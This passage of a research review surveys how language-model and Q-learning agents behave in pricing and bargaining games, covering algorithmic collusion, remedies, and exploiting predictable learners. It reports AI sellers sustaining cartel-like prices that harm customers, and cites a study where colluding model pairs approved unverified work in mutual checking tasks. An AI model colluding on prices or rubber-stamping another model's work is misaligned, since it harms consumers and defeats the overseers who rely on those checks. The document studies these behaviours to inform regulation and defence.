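The last two pairs look the same in ordinary play. In both, the sellers charge twice their cost in nearly every round and earn about one and a half times the competitive profit. They differ when one seller cuts its price. In the pair trained against tit-for-tat, the other seller, a copy of the first, doesn't respond, so the seller that made the cut gains. These agents learnt to avoid provoking retaliation but didn't learn to retaliate themselves. In the pair trained against the cheater, the copy matches the cut, the lower price persists, and the seller that made the cut loses.

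Even this enforcement is fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs against the cheater. Price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, partly because the sellers were charging more than the monopoly price. The agents had also learnt to copy their rival's last price, which was already in the prompt, and this copying happens to punish large cuts.

In none of the nine runs did the agents learn the price war, which would have stopped the cheater and earned more than matching. Reinforcement can strengthen only what an agent tries, and the agents in each run tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cheat. When Tran and Yu replaced one reply in ten with a price war, the agents learnt it in all four runs. In three of them, the agents then used it only in situations like those where it had been forced on them.

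Language models without this training rarely punished price cuts. Multiplying the currency by ten changed the index, which should not happen in equilibrium, so some of their high prices came from anchoring on the numbers in the prompt. GPT-5.2 was the exception in punishing cuts. With the prompt and memory of Fish and colleagues, it matched a 10% cut in full, while a seller maximising current profit would have followed only 37% of it. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its profits were too noisy to show whether the forced cut was profitable. GPT-5.2 retaliates, but there is little evidence that its retaliation keeps prices high.

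### Q-learning agents and a rival that punishes for good

The idea that pricing algorithms punish each other comes from work on Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a value for each price it could charge, given the prices charged in the last round. It updates a value using the profit it receives and the value of the situation that follows. When Calvano and co-authors forced one such agent to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then recovered. The initial cut was unprofitable.

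Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of these agents, stopped the learning and found the same pattern. The average price index was 0.67. But when they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also responded with a cut in 960 pairs. In nine out of ten pairs, every combination of prices led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so play would have recovered from any disturbance.

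Each of the 2,048 agents also played against a grim-trigger rival that started at a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% had undercut it and lost its cooperation for good. These agents had no general caution about punishment. But they could no longer learn and had never met such a rival, so the test does not rule out that they could have learned this caution. The test also measures whether an agent can be deterred, not whether it would punish a rival.

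The strongest evidence comes from comparing different price cuts. A one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and co-authors had reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible plan against each partner's fixed rule, allowing cuts that lasted several rounds, and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study. Prices stayed high because the agents had stopped experimenting before they discovered these plans.

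Tran and Yu force a price cut for one round and classify Q-learning sellers as punishers. The two papers measure much the same response but use different criteria for what counts as a threat. Collusion is an equilibrium only if every deviation is unprofitable, so the stricter calculation is closer to the theory. Nobody has done that calculation for GPT-5.2.

### High prices without threats

Prices can also rise when one seller cannot threaten the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a seller that uses any algorithm with low long-run regret, such as multiplicative weights. If its rival then chooses a profitable pricing policy against that algorithm, prices are well above the competitive level. This holds even if the rival draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the other seller.

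Suppose one customer will pay up to 10 and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. Production costs nothing, and prices are whole numbers. Seller B charges 10 or 5 with equal probability in every round. Seller A could charge 4 and always make the sale, earning 4, or charge 9 and make it half the time, earning 4.5 on average. A low-regret algorithm therefore learns to charge 9. The customer pays 7 on average, and B earns an average of 2.5 a round. If the sellers competed in the ordinary way, neither would charge more than 2. Forcing A to cut its price would reveal no punishment, because B would still choose between 10 and 5 at random.

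How a language model sets prices also affects whether they stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw both sellers' prices from each recent round and chose one price each round could sustain high prices. When both sellers were agents that instead received a summary every 25 rounds and replied with a probability for each possible price, prices moved towards the competitive level.

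Bichler and colleagues built a simple learning rule to mimic the second group. The rule keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts weight towards prices that recently made money, and tries only a few prices above its current range. It resembles reinforcement with a downward bias. It accounts for the low prices when two agents from this group meet, and for their profits against slower learning algorithms, which they undercut.

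### Who profits in a mixed market

Competing firms will often use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the market of Calvano and co-authors for 200 rounds. The sellers used the cheapest models from four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with little or no reasoning. Lee ran eleven combinations of these models 20 times each.

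With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Collusion is harder to sustain than with two sellers. A seller can raise its profit by more than three quarters by undercutting the monopoly price. A permanent return to competitive prices deters this only if the discount factor is at least 0.56, compared with 0.39 for two sellers. The table shows eight of the combinations over the last 50 rounds.

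| Sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers charged so much that they earned less than they would have at competitive prices. Their prices drifted throughout the game and usually ended far above the monopoly level. Customers were about as badly off as under a monopoly, but a regulator looking only at profits would have mistaken the market for a competitive one.

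Opening prices explain much of the rest. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed at the level they had reached, so markets with Gemini and no GPT tended to settle high. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00. The seven differences between mixed and uniform markets are less certain, because none was significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

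The seller that kept prices up rarely profited most. In markets with two sellers of each kind, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When DeepSeek shared a market with Gemini, DeepSeek charged 1.79 and Gemini 1.85, but DeepSeek's profit index was 0.87 and Gemini's was 0.59. When Fish and colleagues paired their two prompts, the agent with the profitability version also charged more and earned less. Lee reports a slightly different order of profits in the market with one seller of each kind, where Claude came first with 0.16, followed by DeepSeek with 0.12, Gemini with 0.09 and GPT with −0.29.

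Lee calls the high prices collusion, but there is little sign that retaliation kept them high. After round 30, Gemini sellers cut their price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. This let DeepSeek stay a few cents below Gemini for the rest of the game. Lee did not force any price cuts, and many of the undercuts may have been too small to provoke a response, so a larger one might have met more retaliation. The agents' notes are a poor guide to whether they retaliated, since Gemini and Claude used words such as "collude" in more than a fifth of their notes while mostly leaving undercutting unpunished.

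### A "trust" parameter that fits any choice

Some studies fit a preference instead of a learning rule. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a Cournot game, in which sellers choose quantities and a larger total lowers everyone's earnings per unit. Their agents ran on Gemini Pro. With quantities x₁ and x₂, agent 1 earns

x₁ · (15 − x₁ − x₂)

In the Nash equilibrium each agent produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces 3.75, both earn 28.1, the most they can earn together.

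Yao and colleagues assume that an agent maximises its own payoff plus θ times the other's payoff, and they call θ trust. (A further term, with weight γ, penalises differences between the two quantities.) Without that term, the best choice of x₁ satisfies 15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ = 0, so

θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂

In round two, agent 1 produced 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5. This gives θ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.40.

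If agent 1 had produced 3, its trust would have been 0.80, and if it had produced 6, its trust would have been −0.40. Every possible quantity corresponds to some value of θ, so the formula fits perfectly whatever the agent does. It restates the choice in different units, and we can test it only by using the value from one round to predict the next.

The published figures allow a test of the trust parameter. Agent 1 produced 3.75 in rounds three, four and five, but its calculated trust rose from 0.50 to 0.875 and then to 1, because the formula includes agent 2's quantity, which was falling. If agent 1's trust had really been 0.50 after round three, it should have responded to agent 2's cut to 4 by producing (15 − 1.5 × 4)/2 = 4.5. Instead it produced 3.75 again, as the rule "repeat the last quantity" predicts.

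Yao and colleagues propose an equation that updates trust based on the number of rounds remaining and how far the other agent has departed from cooperation. Both agents produced 5 in round one, so the equation gives them the same trust in round two, but their calculated values are 0.40 and 0. The equation also keeps trust below 1 in every round after the first, but both agents' calculated trust is 1 in round five.

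Adding γ makes the problem worse, because one choice must then determine two numbers. When the researchers made the opponent produce 5.625, agent 1 produced 5. They assume trust had fallen to zero and conclude that γ was 1, which they interpret as punishment. The same choice also fits γ = 0 with a trust of −0.11. Agent 1 may also have just returned to the equilibrium quantity of 5.

### What each explanation implies for remedies

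If sellers keep prices high for fear of retaliation, a regulator can make high prices less profitable. If an agent repeats prices that have been profitable, lower profits should lead it to change its price even if it has no information about why they fell. An agent that posts a fixed markup or stops near its opening price may not respond to either the changed incentive or the lower profits, and its operator would have to change the prompt, the model or the information it receives. Finding out which explanation applies requires testing a copy of the agent in a simulated market, because a regulator cannot easily force price cuts in a real one.

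Garra compared three interventions in the two-seller market with DeepSeek-V3.1. One warned in the prompt that the market was being monitored. Another subtracted expected damages (a probability of detection times the seller's accumulated overcharge) from profits. The last added a third seller that set random prices centred on about 1.47. The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds, from seven runs for each prompt.

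| Intervention | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.38 |

With the profitability prompt, the damages lowered prices more than the warning did, although the agents saw only their reduced profits and their plans showed no clear awareness of a regulator. This suggests they responded to their earnings rather than to a legal threat. With the undercutting prompt, prices were already below the competitive level, and neither intervention lowered them. The evidence is tentative because Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts with each other, not each intervention with no intervention.

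The third seller had the largest effect, but the end of collusion can't fully explain the low prices that followed. Sellers that stopped colluding should settle at the competitive price of 1.38, and these sellers went below it with both prompts. They may have been chasing the random seller's lowest prices.

Separating Q-learning sellers that have learnt together lowers their prices, at least for a time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs without letting them learn further, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and co-authors had found that such agents partly recover their coordination if they keep learning, but this takes tens of thousands of rounds. A change of partner is less likely to keep language models from reaching high prices. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers had never trained together, yet their markets settled near the monopoly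 price, usually within about 30 rounds.

Operators can also change an agent's preferences through training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to simple games. The self-interested version maximised its own payoff, while the moral version also took into account what would happen if everyone acted as it did. In a repeated duopoly with a prompt that favoured high prices, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged least, though still above the competitive level. With a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less.

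The result for the moral version is puzzling because two sellers who each ask which price would be best for them if everyone charged it should choose the monopoly price. The training must have taught the model something beyond the stated preference, perhaps a concern for customers, so the training formula does not predict the agent's prices.

Collusion may also continue after the incentive for it ends. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this in a task where agents checked each other's work. Colluding pairs of three models still approved unverified work in 56% to 100% of episodes after learning that the reward had stopped.

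## Bargaining and repeated play: can a model of an agent be used to exploit it?

In Lee's markets, DeepSeek earned more than Gemini by staying a few cents below a price that Gemini rarely defended. An opponent with a fitted model of Gemini could look for such opportunities deliberately. But a good fit shows only that an agent is predictable, not that its predictability loses the agent money or that a real adversary could learn enough to profit before the game ends.

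### Committing to a strategy against a learner

The theory is clearest for opponents that are no-regret learners, such as multiplicative weights and EXP3. Their average regret, which is how much more per round they would have earned by always playing the best single action, shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

The game below comes from *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026). The informed player, who knows how the learner learns, chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

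| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −5 | −10, −1 |

In the one-shot equilibrium, the informed player chooses Top two thirds of the time and the learner chooses Left ten times in eleven. On average, the informed player earns 0 and the learner earns 1/3. The informed player would like the learner always to choose Left, but the informed player would then be tempted to play Bottom every time, which would make the learner switch to Right.

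In a repeated game, the informed player can resist that temptation. Suppose it plays Top in a random 70% of rounds, whatever the learner does. Left then earns the learner 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 a round and Right earns 0.4, so the learner settles on Left and the informed player earns 0.3. By lowering the share of Top towards two thirds, the informed player can earn close to 1/3 a round. That limit of 1/3 is its commitment payoff, or Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by announcing a mixture in advance and letting the other player respond. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player can earn almost its commitment payoff against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is dominated.

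The learner also earns more here, 0.6 instead of 1/3, so an opponent can gain from predicting an agent without lowering the agent's payoff.

However, using a slightly wrong model can greatly reduce the informed player's payoff. If the informed player plays Top 65% of the time, the learner prefers Right, and the informed player loses 3.5 a round. Playing Top slightly too often reduces its payoff by 0.03 a round, while playing Top slightly too rarely reduces it by 3.8.

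### Steering a learner beyond the commitment payoff

An informed player can sometimes earn more by changing its play partway through. This example is from Deng and colleagues, with 0.1 in place of a very small number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The informed player profits only when it plays Bottom more than half the time and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom that often, the learner prefers Middle, so the informed player's commitment payoff is 0. It also gets no more than 0 in any one-shot equilibrium.

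Now suppose the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. The informed player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left, for about 50 rounds |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right, for about 450 rounds |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

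The informed player earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 a round over the whole game. Middle is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but the learner never plays it because Middle's cumulative payoff fell too far behind in the first half.

The learner ends with a total of 0, as it would have by always playing Middle or Right, so it has no ordinary regret. Swap regret is stricter because it is calculated separately for the rounds in which the learner played each action. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 450. Deng and colleagues proved that the informed player can earn no more than the commitment payoff against a learner with low swap regret. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a constant-sum game, which rules out this kind of steering in many of the games used to test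 language models.

### What the informed player has to know

A good plan for exploiting a learner can be much harder to find than to carry out. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's, even when given the learning rule and all the payoffs. The proof uses games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't show that a learner in a small game is safe from exploitation. The problem is easy in zero-sum games, because playing the best response to the learner's current action probabilities in each round is nearly optimal.

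An opponent that does not know the learner's payoffs must discover them. Against some no-regret learners, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions. Handina and colleagues proved that an accurate simulator of the learner can make this growth polynomial. For a language model, a copy with the same prompt could serve as the simulator, an advantage the opponent would rarely have against a person. But if the opponent cannot tell whether its information about the learner is accurate, no method can always guarantee both a payoff close to what it could get by committing to a strategy when the information is good and low regret when it is bad.

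A player can lose even the basic advantage when it faces two no-regret learners instead of one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which such a player earns less than its commitment payoff.

### Are language models no-regret learners?

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open-weight models. They showed each model the past losses or payoffs of every action and asked how likely it would be to choose each action next. In most tests, including repeated games between copies of the same model, average regret fell as play went on, sometimes faster than for standard no-regret algorithms.

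Even when average regret falls, it can fall very slowly. In 500-round tests with random losses and a summary of past results, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.52 to 0.68 for the algorithms. At a power of 0.85, a game must become about 100 times longer to halve the average regret, but only about six times longer at 0.6.

The models also failed when losses depended on their own probabilities, which is the situation that matters most for exploitation. Park and colleagues assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions GPT-4 had just given the higher probability, and 0 to the other. A model that puts probability m on its preferred action loses 10m a round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so regret is at least 10m − 5 a round. Only a model that stays close to 50:50 can avoid this regret. Neither GPT-4 nor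 GPT-4 Turbo showed convincing evidence of falling average regret in this test, or in one where the better action alternated with some noise.

These models are old, and low regret against random losses is weak evidence of how a newer agent would perform against an adversary. If an agent is not a no-regret learner, neither of Deng and colleagues' theorems applies. An opponent may then be unable to teach it the desired response, or may be able to gain far more than the commitment payoff.

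### Opponent profiles in 298,357 games

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, tried to use opponent models in games played partly in words. In August 2026 they entered five agents on GLEE, a platform with three kinds of game. In bargaining, players divide a pot through alternating offers. In negotiation, they trade one item whose value to each side is private. In persuasion, a buyer repeatedly decides whether to purchase after talking to a seller. Over 15 days the agents played 298,357 games and made 3,144,076 decisions. The agents combined fixed economic rules with calls to Claude Sonnet 5, so the results do not describe Claude alone.

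The researchers used fixed rules to label opponents by their offers, messages and decisions. There were seven labels, including collaborative, competitive-hardline and manipulative, and an opponent could receive several or none in each game. The most common label was competitive-hardline in bargaining (11.0% of games) and negotiation (44.6%), and assertive in persuasion (16.5%). In bargaining, the shares of all seven labels add up to only 31.9%, so the opponent received no label in at least two thirds of games.

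Zhang and colleagues then looked for a finer "structure" behind each profile, using ten operations such as planning, memory and evaluating. In the recorded games, however, they measured these operations in their own agents' decision records, so the results describe how those agents behaved against hardline or assertive opponents, not how the opponents made decisions.

### Changed strategies, uncertain profits

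Zhang and colleagues tested whether structural information helps by comparing agents with and without it. The information was the strengths of the ten operations in a simulator built from equations, and selected facts about the game state and the conversation so far in live games. The table shows the effect of adding this information. Live scores are percentiles among results from the same role and settings.

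| Game | Strategy choices changed in simulation | Change in simulated score | Change in live score | 95% interval for live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 10.5% | −0.09 | +2.5 | −13.1 to +18.6 |
| Negotiation | 12.8% | +0.23 | +1.9 | −8.4 to +12.2 |
| Persuasion | 63.9% | about 0 | −1.5 | −13.0 to +10.2 |
| Persuasion, second version | | | +7.3 | −0.4 to +15.0 |

In the simulated persuasion game, the information changed nearly two thirds of the choices but not the average score. This could happen if the agent switched between strategies that were about equally good. In the first live version, a change of strategy could also leave the agent's message the same. The second version let the information change the message or purchase, and the two policies then proposed different responses in 57.6% of eligible turns.

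The 7.3-point gain in that version is the most promising result, but it doesn't isolate the value of knowing the opponent. The informed agent used new rules for its messages and purchases, and those rules might have helped against any opponent. The researchers also stopped after 866 of 1,000 planned games.

All the live intervals include zero, so the study establishes that behaviour changed but does not settle whether profit did. The samples were small because the comparison covered only automated opponents that had already shown the target profile. That left 50 negotiation games per condition. If the true gain were 1.9 points, an interval that excluded zero would require about 1,500 games per condition, which is feasible on a platform where the same agents played almost 100,000 negotiations in 15 days.

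In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) also found that telling agents what their counterparts valued did not reliably get them better deals. The agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning, but they often offered what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements.

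### Where predictability costs money

The clearest evidence of a cost comes from a game in which an agent should randomise. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models an uneven version of Matching Pennies. One set of payoffs, in hypothetical dollars, was:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

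In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because Column could exploit any other mixture. This holds however large Row's prize is when Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Column plays Left one time in eight. Row then earns $18.75 on average and Column earns $15.

When they could reason but had no random number generator, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time in Row's position, as people also do. Column can respond by always playing Right. Against GPT-6 Luna, which chose Top in 97.5% of its answers, Column would earn $19.75 and Luna only $10.25, which is 45% less than Luna's equilibrium payoff. In many answers, other models worked out the equilibrium mixture correctly but still argued for a single action.

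Language models can also lose money when pressured in a negotiation. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort earned almost nothing as a buyer against one type of hostile seller, while a buyer trained for the task kept a clear surplus. A low buyer surplus does not prove that the seller gained, because the two may have failed to reach a deal.

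### Can an adversary learn enough in time?

An adversary needs very little data to exploit a model in Foster's game. Foster chose the opponent's action from half of a model's answers to each prompt (only five answers for Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and tested that action on the other half. Even when the models had a random number generator, the opponent gained about 4% to 14% over equilibrium against four of the six. An adversary could collect such answers from other copies of the model before playing against its target.

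But it would need the same prompt, or one very like it. When the payoffs favoured neither action, the models nearly always picked whichever the prompt listed first, so an opponent could not have predicted their choices without knowing the order. Each decision was also a separate conversation, so the models could not adjust their play in response to losses. Over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where agents did see the results, adaptive bots failed to hold GPT 5.1 or the Gemini models below the win rate of random play.

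Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a successful adversary for repeated games. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model. The target updated its weights every 20 rounds, and the adversary updated its own after observing five of the target's updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the adversary ended up earning 3.96 a round and the target 0.10. When two ordinary learners played each other, both defected and earned 1 a round, so the target would have done far better to defect too, and a no-regret learner would not have kept earning so little.

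Training lasted 200 to 300 epochs. If each epoch was one full set of parallel games, training took at least 100,000 rounds. Most agents keep the same weights during a game, so the result applies mainly to systems that continue to train on their interactions.

An adversary can quickly exploit an agent's fixed habit if it has seen that habit under a similar prompt. For bargaining, the GLEE study provides no reliable evidence that using a model of the opponent improves an agent's payoff within a game.

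### Defences and their cost to cooperation

Randomising protects an agent in games like Matching Pennies, but language models do it badly without help. Foster asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason, they almost always chose the more likely letter. When the models were shown their earlier choices and told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent that always expected a switch would usually be right.

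With a random number generator, all six models followed stated probabilities closely, but in the game they had to decide whether to use it. The table shows Row's choices under the payoffs above (averaged with two versions in which every payoff was multiplied by 10 or 100) and how much more than its equilibrium payoff Column would earn by always playing Right.

| Model | Top, no generator | Column's gain | Top, generator available | Column's gain |
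|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 30% | 55.0% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 32% | 58.3% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 33% | 78.1% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 33% | 99.0% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 33% | 73.7% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 31% | 52.8% | 2% |

The smallest gains may be due to chance. Gemma used the generator in only 21 of 1,440 such decisions, which explains why it gained almost no protection. An operator that knows the right mixture can avoid the problem by specifying that mixture and supplying the generator.

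In games of cooperation, randomising can lower both players' payoffs. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against tit-for-tat. If it defects once at random and then cooperates again, it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and its partner earns 0 and then 5, so each loses a point. Against grim trigger, the same defection ends cooperation for good. For cooperation to last, a partner has to be able to predict that it will continue and that defection will bring retaliation.

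Hiding old rounds from the agent can make it harder to steer. If the learner in the three-action game remembered only the last ten rounds, it would switch to Middle soon after the informed player switched to Bottom, and the plan that earned 900 points would instead lose about 980. An opponent that knew about the short memory would plan differently, but it could not build a misleading record over hundreds of rounds. Short histories also preserved cooperation in several of the games Liu and colleagues studied. But an agent with a short memory has less evidence for recognising its opponent's habits.

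Hiding the agent's record from other players also removes its reputation. In the lending game of Camerer and colleagues, strategic teaching works only because later lenders can see whether the borrower repaid. If they couldn't see this, an ordinary borrower would default, and lenders who foresaw the default would refuse to lend, leaving both sides worse off.

Changing the prompt makes earlier observations less useful to an adversary, but the operator cannot be sure how the agent will behave under the new prompt. Huynh and colleagues found that models which did relatively well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in English tended to do worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa. Telling an agent to maximise its own points, as Pal and colleagues did, can protect it from defectors, but the agent gives up mutual cooperation. In repeated negotiation, a fixed cautious strategy can fall arbitrarily far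 short of the best one, according to *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026).

Training for low swap regret would address steering more directly, because it limits an informed opponent to its commitment payoff while still allowing outcomes like that of the first game, where both players gained. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proves that a suitable training objective can produce a learner with low swap regret, but only in a minimal version of the network behind language models.
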